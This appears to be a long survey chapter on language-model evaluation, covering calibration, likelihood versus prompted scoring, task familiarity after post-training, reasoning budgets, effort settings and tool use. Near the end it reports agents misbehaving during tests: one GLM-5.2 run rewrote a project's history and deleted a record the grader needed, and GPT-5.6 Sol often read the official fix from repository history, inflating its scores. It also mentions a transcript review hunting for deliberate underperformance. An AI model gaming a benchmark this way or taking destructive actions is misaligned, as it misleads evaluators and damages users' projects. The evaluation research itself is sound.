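A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. An evaluator can measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to an answer or by a percentage the model writes. Post-training may affect these two measures differently, and Gemma's 99.5% shows that a tuned model's token probability can be very high without reflecting any confidence in an answer.

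Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating a model's uncertainty. One of its methods shows a model a question and the answer it gave, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the word "True". Guo and colleagues measured how well this probability separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three Qwen3 models averaged 0.47 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The models were usually about to write a label such as "(A)" instead of "True". Comparing the probability of "True" with that of "False" at the same position raised the average to 0.86, so the models' probabilities did contain information about which answers were right.

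Separating right from wrong answers is not enough for good calibration. In the experiment with 100 readers, predictions were scored against whether the same model had answered correctly when given only the note. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average separation for the Qwen3 models from 0.49 to 0.62. But the average squared error of the predictions was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 that a constant prediction of 50% would have scored. The numbers that models wrote without this opening were not very informative either. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages.

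All the models in these confidence tests had been post-trained, so the results can't show whether post-training improved or damaged calibration. A fair comparison would measure a model's confidence the same way before and after post-training.

### Ranking statements and answering questions in 95 models

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compares likelihood scoring with written answers. It covers 95 base and tuned models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, and almost 89,000 questions from ten multiple-choice datasets. In the prompted test, each model was given a question and its options and wrote up to 15 tokens. A regular expression then extracted the answer.

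For the likelihood test, another model turned every option into a statement. The technetium question would give four, such as "Roughly one sixteenth of the sample remains at noon the next day." The researchers gave the tested model each statement alone, without the question or the other options, and calculated the statement's perplexity, exp(−*L*/*N*), where *L* is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, as in the cloze format, and *N* is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model got the item right if the true statement had the lowest perplexity.

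Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size and changed little with tuning, while prompted accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models often scored much lower when prompted than on the statements, while large models scored much higher. Prompted accuracy first exceeded statement accuracy at smaller sizes in tuned models than in base models.

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into an answer, and changes the preferences themselves less. The earlier crossing point in tuned models is consistent with this conclusion. But prompted accuracy rose about as steeply with size in base models as in tuned ones, so tuning can't fully explain the growing gap. Larger models have usually trained on more text as well, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of size from that of training data.

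The slow rise on statements is also only weak evidence that the models' knowledge grew slowly. Perplexity depends on how common the wording is, and the researchers did not apply the kind of prior correction described earlier. The average gap in perplexity between a model's first and second choices was mostly close to zero, so small differences in wording could have decided many items.

In a control experiment on 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues used ordinary likelihood scoring, with the question and all the options in the prompt. Accuracy rose with model size at about the same rate as prompted accuracy, and the slopes did not differ significantly. The contrast in the main experiment therefore seems to come less from writing an answer than from having the question and all the options in the prompt to compare. But the two scores were only moderately correlated across models, at 0.54, so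 one can't replace the other when judging a particular model.

This matters for *Global PIQA*, which uses cloze scores for base models and written answers for tuned ones. The tuned models see all the solutions and must end their replies with "The best answer is:" and a letter, which a program then looks for. The cloze version is closer to the statement test than to the control. If its scores also rise slowly with size, the lead of tuned models over base models would widen in larger models even if tuning added no common sense. *Global PIQA*'s main results avoid this by using written answers throughout. The benchmark's software supports both formats for every item, so an evaluator comparing a base model with its tuned version can run the tuned one in both formats to see how much the format alone changes its score.

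## Whether post-training adds ability or familiarity with the test

The base model Qwen2.5-7B solves 34.5% of the competition problems in MATH500 on a single attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solves about 75% after reinforcement learning on 2,000 other mathematics problems. The training may have taught the model mathematics, or the model may have already known most of the mathematics and learned to work through a problem, give the answer in the required form and stop, as the test requires.

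Task familiarity is how well a model's training has prepared it for the form of a test, as distinct from the ability tested. It differs from having seen the test items. A model trained on the technetium question and its answer could reply "C" without using the half-life. If it had instead practised on thousands of other four-option questions, it would be good at picking a letter but would still need the half-life to work out the answer. Outsiders can rarely rule out that a model has seen the items. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on this overlap, and that third parties cannot access the training data.

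### Giving every model the same preparation

In July 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed a remedy for unequal familiarity: train every model on the same task-relevant data, then test. They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that date, some developers began to mix instruction data into text prediction, or to choose training text by its effect on benchmark scores. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers fitted this formula:

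*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in training, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and *r* is the chance score. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models gained the most, and the advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each of the larger older models and left another copy alone. This created gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points between the two groups, which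 disappeared when the researchers trained both groups further.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU, because a model that had memorised the answers should do better in any format. The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU, 12 on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag in the lettered format, but had almost no lead in the cloze format. The multiple-choice training data also consisted largely of reading comprehension, which can't have taught the older models much of the law or chemistry in MMLU. The GSM8K result is more ambiguous, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems could easily teach some mathematics.

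In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 base and instruction-tuned models separately for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.52 under ordinary testing and 0.76 after the training. It rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. In one question-answering ranking, the base model Gemma-2-9B came first and its instruction-tuned version 17th, but after identical training they came first and second, so familiarity with the test can evidently favour a base model too.

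The researchers describe what they measure as a model's potential. For base models, they could largely predict the ranking after fine-tuning from how well each model predicted ordinary text before it (an average tau of 0.78), so the new order was not arbitrary. But consistent rankings don't prove that the differences fine-tuning removed were all due to familiarity with the test. The rankings would also have moved closer together if one developer had taught a model a real skill and the shared training then taught that skill to every other model.

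### One labelled item, then a majority vote

Supervised fine-tuning needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack, and the choice of data affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of reasoning data. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They proposed a method that instead uses the benchmark itself and hardly any answers.

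The method starts with reinforcement learning on a single item whose answer is known. The model writes 32 responses, and each gets a reward *r* of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The software then computes an advantage for each response,

(*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 8 of the 32 responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Repeated many times, this teaches the model what an acceptable response looks like.

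Next, the model practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers. It again writes 32 responses to each question, and the software treats the most common final answer as correct. Suppose 12 responses give the right answer and the other 20 are scattered over many wrong ones. The right answer is then the most common, so training can push the model's success rate on that question from 38% towards 100%. If a wrong answer is the most common, training reinforces the mistake.

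Wang and Heckel applied both stages to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to variants that other researchers had tuned for reasoning. The variants' published scores averaged 27 points above the base model's. After the training, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several variants. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which stayed ahead. Its developers had trained it on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, a process called distillation.

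The size of the drop is less certain than it looks, because the scores before training came from other papers with their own setups. Wang and Heckel also limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which may have held back models trained to reason at length. A small Llama model shows how much this could matter. Its base version had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500 and scored 40.5% after the training, while its tuned version went from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap between them shrank by about 44 points, nearly 4 of which came from the tuned version's lower score and the rest from the base version's improvement. The published 0.6% was clearly a very poor measure of what the base version could do.

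A model might also improve only on the questions it had practised. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained models on a random half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was almost the same on each half. The gains therefore carry over to new problems of the same kind, which could be because the models became familiar with the task or because they became better at mathematics.

### What a model can readily learn

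Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains from post-training are artifacts of task familiarity, but their results support a narrower claim. Training a base model changes it, so its score afterwards reflects what it can readily learn from that training. The majority-vote stage is reinforcement learning on hundreds of mathematics problems, fairly similar to the training that produced many of the tuned variants. If both kinds of training make a model better at mathematics, the base model will catch up even though the original gain was real, because that gain was easy to reproduce.

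Comparing the stages supports the same conclusion. On MATH500, the majority-vote stage alone helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than the single labelled item alone. One item is enough to teach an answer format, so the larger gain probably includes something else, such as choosing a good approach more consistently. Training the base model on very easy problems in the same format, then measuring how much of the gap closed, would be a cleaner test of familiarity.

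Whether greater consistency counts as ability depends on what the score is for. A company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work should care about what the model can readily learn, and may do well to pick a base model even if its initial score is poor. Someone who will use the model as it is needs the score it gets without training for the test, since they won't benefit from that training.

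### The clinical benchmark

MIMIC-CDM tests whether a model can diagnose patients from their history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. It has no training set, and making one would require expensive work by clinicians. Wang and Heckel used the version that gives the model all the information at once. For the first stage on this benchmark, they used four labelled cases, one for each condition. They used the remaining cases for the majority vote and the test.

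Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing among four conditions, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model that was already instruction-tuned, rose from 69.4% to 86%, so unfamiliarity can be a problem for instruction-tuned models as well as base models. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B reached about the accuracy that human doctors had in an earlier study. An evaluator who ran only the ordinary test would have badly underestimated these models.

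The labelled cases were essential for at least one model. Without them, majority-vote training led Qwen2.5-1.5B to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, for an accuracy of 25%. The training rewards answers that match the model's most common answer, so a model that always gives the same answer earns the full reward whether it is right or wrong.

The comparison with doctors provides little evidence about clinical practice. The prompt included diagnostic criteria, another model had shortened the long reports, and the models may have learned from the labelled cases that only four answers occur. Wang and Heckel did not test the version in which a model must choose which examinations to request. The check on unseen items covered only MATH500, so it is less clear how well the clinical gains would carry over to new patients.

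### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Another way to separate ability from familiarity is to leave the base model unchanged and give it many attempts. Yue and colleagues reasoned that if reinforcement learning adds new abilities, the tuned model should solve problems that its base model can't solve even in hundreds of tries. They measured this by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 difficult mathematics problems it had not trained on.

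| Steps of reinforcement learning | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in other models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in programming and visual reasoning. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, at least once. Its tuned version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind makes existing solutions more likely and does not add new ones. Distillation, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved however many attempts were allowed, which fits the lasting lead of DeepSeek-R1-Distill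 in Wang and Heckel's experiment.

Luck doesn't seem to explain much of the result, even though the model had so many attempts to hit on the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one response contained correct reasoning. The pattern also appeared in programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

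These curves are good evidence about where the solutions came from, but weaker evidence that post-training adds no new ability. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 256, so its pass@256 on that problem is already close to the maximum. Raising the success rate from 1% to 90% would barely change pass@256, but it would make the model useful on that problem for the first time. The "existing" solutions therefore include ones that a user would almost never see.

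### Replies to the pass@k argument

The advantage formula helps explain why ordinary reinforcement learning might not enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If every response to a problem is wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tries to overcome this limit. In each of three rounds, the researchers found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning.

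Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. So post-training can extend the range of problems a model solves. But using a teacher's solutions is small-scale distillation, which Yue and colleagues already accepted as a source of new ability, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning alone could have produced the gain.

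Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, challenge the conclusion more directly. They studied tool-using agents, varying the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use. The tuned agent's lead over its base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of the result in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on matched data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve, so Zhai and Shao credit the gain to the agent's own exploration during training.

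Familiarity may still play a part in that result. If a base model has an even chance of writing each tool request correctly and a task needs ten requests, it gets all ten right in only about one attempt in a thousand. Hundreds of attempts may fail even if the model could otherwise do the task. Comparing the two models after training both on the request format would help separate ability from familiarity.

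Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined individual responses to find where the gain from reinforcement learning came from. The training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The tuned model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2%, recovering about 35% of the gain. An opening word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain looks much more like familiarity than new skill. The 35% is a rough estimate, since forcing "Alright, I" raised the score only to 11.6%.

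They also ran the two models together, letting the base model write the response but using the tuned model's choice wherever the models' most probable next tokens differed. These replacements occurred at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the gain, and most were ordinary changes of wording. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the tuned model's habit of checking its reasoning, cut the base model's score to 4.5%. The tuned model had apparently learned which choice to make at particular points, and a general instruction to reflect more would not have replaced that.

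At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of problems and the tuned model 61.4%, but the combination solved 67.5%. The tuned model's choices were therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggested. Its responses were much more similar to one another than the base model's were, which may have limited how many different problems it could solve. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that the combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and that the result doesn't prove the tuned model had found solutions unavailable to the base model.

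*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a smaller example from a 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It calls this result "decisive", which is too strong for one inexpensive test with such small changes. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent on tasks it can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability, given enough training. This fits most of the evidence, although it is hard to tell in advance which tasks are at that edge, and contaminated benchmarks can make it harder.

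### From small mathematics models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, short runs of reinforcement learning and problems with a single checkable answer. The base models were often already strong in mathematics. Such models have much of the necessary knowledge before post-training, so a large share of the gain probably comes from training them to use it. That share could be quite different for a frontier model whose developer has done far more reinforcement learning across many kinds of task. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result, and suggested longer interaction with an environment as a possible way to overcome the limit.

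A base model's score on an unfamiliar test is a poor baseline for measuring what post-training added, whatever the model's size. When developers mix instruction data into text-prediction training, as the Olmo team did, the base model may also have already had some of the preparation that evaluators attribute to post-training.

Outsiders usually can't run the comparison on frontier models, because companies rarely release the base versions and some make fine-tuning difficult. The majority-vote method suits tasks with short final answers but works poorly for programming, where two correct programs can look quite different. Wang and Heckel have not yet extended it to agents.

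## How the reasoning budget changes scores and rankings

A token limit such as Wang and Heckel's can lower a reasoning model's score by cutting off its working. On the technetium question, such a model might spend 300 tokens recalling the half-life, counting the halvings and checking the result before it replies "C". A 200-token limit would stop it before it answers. The grader would then find no letter and mark the item wrong, even if the working already contained "one sixteenth". According to *What Broke & Why*, evaluators often copy such limits from tests of models that don't reason, where the limits were high enough.

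*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends checking the truncation rate, the share of responses that reach the limit. If the truncation rate is *t* and a share *a* of the finished responses is right, the score is (1 − *t*)*a*. Without a limit, it would be

(1 − *t*)*a* + *tb*,

where *b* is the share of the cut-off responses that would have ended in a right answer. The evaluator can't know *b* without raising the limit, so the unlimited score could be anywhere from the measured score to *t* above it. In one example from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a limit of 512 tokens gave a truncation rate of 3.0% and an accuracy of 92.04%. Doubling the limit reduced the rate to 0.2% and added 1.14 points. If the other responses stayed the same, the model was right on about 95% of those it had finished under the lower limit but only about 41% of the newly finished ones. Long working tends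 to go with hard items, so it would be a mistake to assume that *b* equals *a*.

A token limit that is sufficient for one benchmark can be too low for another. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the eight models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) had truncation rates below 1% on MATH-500 but up to 11% on AIME. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) raised the limit for Phi-4-reasoning-plus to about 24,000 tokens on one type of task, and the model's truncation rate fell from 95.7% to 8.1%. On another type, 48.5% of the model's responses still reached the limit.

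Truncation can also distort the apparent effect of difficulty on accuracy. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary addition problems of various sizes, and 3% to 25% of the responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format. Truncation was most common on medium-sized problems, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the problems grew.

### Token limits and effort settings

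A token limit cuts off a model's output when it reaches a set length, whereas an effort setting changes how much the model tends to write before ending the response itself. Anthropic describes effort as a "behavioral signal". In its Claude models, effort affects all tokens, including replies and tool calls, while a separate thinking budget only caps the reasoning. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* also describes a hard limit on the combined reasoning and reply for each request.

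*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) limited Qwen3-4B to 2,048 tokens, which cut off 93.3% of its responses and lowered its average on four reasoning benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions trained to reason briefly used about as many tokens as the limited model but stayed within 1.4 points of the original score. A low score under a tight limit is therefore poor evidence that the task needs more tokens, because the model may just not have been trained to reason briefly.

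Reasoning that is cut short can be worse than none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), a Gemini model solved 67% of a set of AIME problems without reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning. When each model had only a tenth of the tokens that had worked best for it, a Grok model still solved 83%, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none.

Developers build their effort settings in different ways. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, give these examples:

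| Model | Method behind the setting |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Training to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt |
| Qwen3 | Software that interrupts the reasoning once it has used its budget |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Distillation from specialist models trained with different penalties for length |
| Kimi K3 | A training penalty for exceeding a token budget that varies by problem |
| Inkling | Reinforcement learning with a numerical effort value and a cost for every token |

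Reasoning settings differ between models. Qwen3's setting is a token limit. "High" is the lowest reasoning setting for GLM-5.2 but the middle of three for Kimi K3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes a number instead of a label, and *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that raising it from 25 to 100 lifted the model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% while using about 2.5 times as many tokens. If an evaluator doesn't specify a setting, the model uses the developer's default. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that in July 2026 the default was medium for GPT-5.6 and, according to Anthropic's documentation, high for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.

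Matching the labels can produce opposite rankings. Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, tested models on puzzles about networks in which counters move from place to place by fixed rules. A model might have to find the fewest moves that bring enough counters to one place. Blind guessing scores about 25% overall. These are the results on the hardest puzzles:

| Effort setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
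|---|---|---|
| Medium | 31.3% | 52.6% |
| High | 59.8% | 55.0% |
| Extra high | 77.8% | 56.5% |

Grok leads by 21 points at medium effort and trails by 21 at extra high. Across the benchmark, models often used very different numbers of tokens at settings with similar labels, so running two developers' models at "medium" is a weak basis for comparing them.

### Four models under seven token limits

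In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four models the same questions under seven token limits, from 64 to 4,096, and collected 56,476 answers. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.3 70B are instruction-tuned models, while gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3 32B reason before they reply. They marked a response wrong if it reached the limit before giving an answer. The table shows the two best models at a low limit and at the highest limit.

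| Benchmark | Limit | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4% | gpt-oss 20B, 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | gpt-oss 20B, 94.9% | Qwen3 32B, 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 512 | Llama-3.3 70B, 49.4% | gpt-oss 20B, 30.0% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | gpt-oss 20B, 70.8% | Llama-3.3 70B, 67.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 512 | Llama-3 8B, 21.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 13.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,096 | gpt-oss 20B, 51.0% | Llama-3.3 70B, 50.0% |

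The reversal on GSM8K is clear. Llama-3.3 70B gained about 15 points between 256 and 4,096 tokens, while Qwen3 32B gained 84. The leads at 4,096 tokens on the other two benchmarks were not statistically significant. On GPQA-Diamond at 512 tokens, even the best score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so the smallest model's first place probably had more to do with how often it finished answering than with what it knew.

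Even a 4,096-token limit cut off 59.7% of Qwen3 32B's responses on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.5% of Llama-3.3 70B's. To see how much truncation affected the rankings, Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models only on items that all four had finished. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss 20B came first when unfinished answers were marked wrong, but Qwen3 32B led with 86.7% on the items all four had finished.

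The ordinary ranking suits someone who needs an answer within 4,096 tokens. The ranking based only on items that every model finished comes closer to what the models can do with enough tokens, but it leaves out the items on which some model ran long, which are probably harder. Finding out whether Qwen3 would keep its lead on those items would require a higher token limit. Restricting the comparison to finished items also doesn't always favour the model that truncation hurt most. On the 71 GPQA-Diamond questions that all four models finished, gpt-oss 20B beat Qwen3 32B by 85.9% to 64.8%.

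On 3% to 19% of items, depending on the model and benchmark, a model's answer was right at one limit and wrong at a higher one, even after the researchers had excluded cut-off responses. They attribute this to overthinking, in which further reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but small numerical differences between runs, or between the companies running the models, seem a likelier cause. The prompts didn't mention the limit, and the software was set to pick the most probable token every time, so a response that ended by itself under the lower limit should have come out the same under the higher one. Llama-3 8B, which ran on three companies' servers, had the most cases. Reruns at a single limit would show how many answers change by chance.

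The exact crossover points are unlikely to hold for current frontier models, because the four models had 8 to 70 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens is a small allowance by late-2026 standards. Sun and colleagues allowed 128,000 tokens per response on AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

### Unused budgets and diminishing returns

Once a limit is high enough, raising it further does little. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested four models on multiple-choice questions with reasoning budgets of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens. The larger budget raised scores by only 0.48 to 2.10 points, and the models used on average 7% to 20% of it. Moon found that none of 360 responses to the 30 AIME 2026 problems reached a limit of 64,000 tokens.

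Turning reasoning on at all can matter much more. Going from no reasoning to the 8,192-token budget added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Preet and colleagues checked the token counts and found that these two models did no reasoning when it was turned off, but GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions.

On some tasks, asking for step-by-step working in the prompt is a poor substitute for a model's built-in reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.7% on a sample of PetriBench when the prompt asked for step-by-step working and 24.2% when it did not. At medium reasoning effort, it scored 54.3% with that request and 56.1% without it. The visible working was sometimes as long as the model's usual reasoning, but Koussios and colleagues found that the model often stated intermediate results without deriving them, a difference that token counts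 alone can't capture. But on the multiple-choice questions in *ReasonLab*, prompts that asked for reasoning added about four points for models that were not already reasoning and nothing measurable for those that were.

The gain from extra reasoning also depends on how much room for improvement a benchmark leaves. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports that moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra high effort added 0.3 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.3 on HLE, a set of very hard expert questions. The same step added 18 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest PetriBench puzzles. A negligible gain on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that more reasoning wouldn't help on other tasks.

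All these tests give each question its own budget. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models a single budget for up to 20 questions. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order presented, and the questions' point values had almost no effect.

### What effort changes in an agent

An agent makes many requests to its model, so a limit on each request doesn't cap the whole run. Sun and colleagues tested eight models at several effort settings, including as agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which require changes to real software projects. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, raising effort from low to extra high increased the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Across all models and benchmarks, the top setting cost up to 42 times as much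 as the lowest on tasks the model solved at both.

Switching reasoning off sometimes raised costs. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. Each call reprocesses the run's growing history, so the cost of extra calls can exceed the savings on reasoning.

At higher effort, agents also checked their work more. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, it averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. More checking does not guarantee a better result, because an agent may check the wrong thing. One GLM-5.2 run at maximum effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a record that the grader required, while a run at lower effort passed.

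GPT-5.6 Sol also looked up existing solutions more often at higher effort. The original SWE-Bench Pro files can include a project's later history, which contains the official fix. The agent read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both settings. Much of its apparent gain from effort therefore seems to have come from reading the fix, though with only 44 tasks and one run per setting, the test could have missed a real gain of several points. Kimi K3 did improve with effort in the corrected version, from 54.5% to 70.5%.

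Models also sometimes failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and failed eight it had previously solved. In a separate check with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found such reversals about as often as expected by chance, so a single run can't show that extra effort made a task harder.

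They also tried starting at the lowest reasoning setting and retrying at the highest only when a correctness check failed. Compared with always using the highest setting, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less. The comparison favors this method because it allows a second attempt on every failed task, which makes its score closer to pass@2 than to an ordinary success rate.

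### Reporting a score with its budget

A score for a reasoning model means little without the exact effort setting, the token limit and the average number of tokens used. A label such as "high" is not enough, and "default" is even less informative because defaults differ and can change. Developers often hide the reasoning text, but they usually report how many tokens they billed for it. Averages can also hide large variation. On one AIME problem, Moon made five identical requests to Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, and the most expensive response cost about 600 times as much as the cheapest.

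Evaluators should report the truncation rate next to the score. Moon sorts responses into right answers, wrong answers, answers missing because of the token limit, answers missing for other reasons, and provider failures, so that readers can tell a model that was wrong from one that ran out of tokens. If the truncation rate is substantial, the evaluator should raise the limit and test again. If the purpose is to predict performance under a fixed limit, the original score is still valid, but the report should label it as a score under that limit. For agents, the report should also give any limits on calls, time and money. In SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, a successful run that costs more than $5 counts as a failure.

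When the evaluation budget allows testing at several reasoning settings, a curve is better than a single score. Koussios and colleagues plot accuracy against the average number of reasoning tokens at each setting, so readers can compare models at similar token use even if their settings have different names. Curves made by varying effort should not be plotted on the same axes as curves made by imposing token limits, because the Qwen3-4B experiment gave very different scores for the same number of tokens. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computation, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. Koussios and colleagues therefore also plot accuracy against price, and on that plot more model families offer a competitive trade-off.

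## What search and code tools change about a test

A larger reasoning budget is little help to a model that never learned the half-life of technetium-99m, but a search tool can find the number and a code tool can do the arithmetic.

### One tool call, step by step

When an evaluator gives a model the technetium question and a search tool, the software first adds the tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs to the prompt. The model may then write a structured request, such as search(query="technetium-99m half-life"). The software detects the request, pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's context, the text the model receives at its next step. The model then makes another request or answers.

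Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divide web search into two operations. A search returns a ranked list of web addresses with short extracts, and a visit opens one of the pages and extracts or summarises what is relevant. They write the record of a whole run as

*H* = {*q*, (*τ*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀), (*τ*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*τ*ₜ, *a*ₜ)},

where *q* is the question, *τ* is the model's reasoning at a step, *a* is its action and *o* is what came back. The last action is the answer, so nothing comes back after it. The model chooses each step on the basis of everything before it, which means that a misleading page from the second step can still affect the answer at the tenth.

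A code tool works the same way. The model writes a line such as 0.5 ** (24 / 6), and the software runs it and adds the result, 0.0625, to the context.

### How tool use fails

A model with a search tool may instead answer from memory and get a fact wrong, such as a half-life. It may also write a malformed request, such as one with no query, that the software can't run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions one malformed call in a review of 800 transcripts, after which the model's response turned into gibberish. The review was meant to find deliberate underperformance, so it is weak evidence of how often models make small syntax errors and recover.

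Poor queries seem to be a bigger problem. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) studied agents' searches on BrowseComp-Plus, which has them look for hard-to-find facts in a fixed library of documents. More than half of every model's queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in the search results. Starting from a guess is reasonable, but when a query failed, the agents often just reworded it.

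The agents also often failed to use the evidence they found. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues found that websites sometimes list a question's options in a different order from the test, so even a correct result can mislead an agent at first, though the agent may correct itself a step or two later. A program can also run without errors and still give the wrong answer, for example if the model entered the time in days and the half-life in hours.

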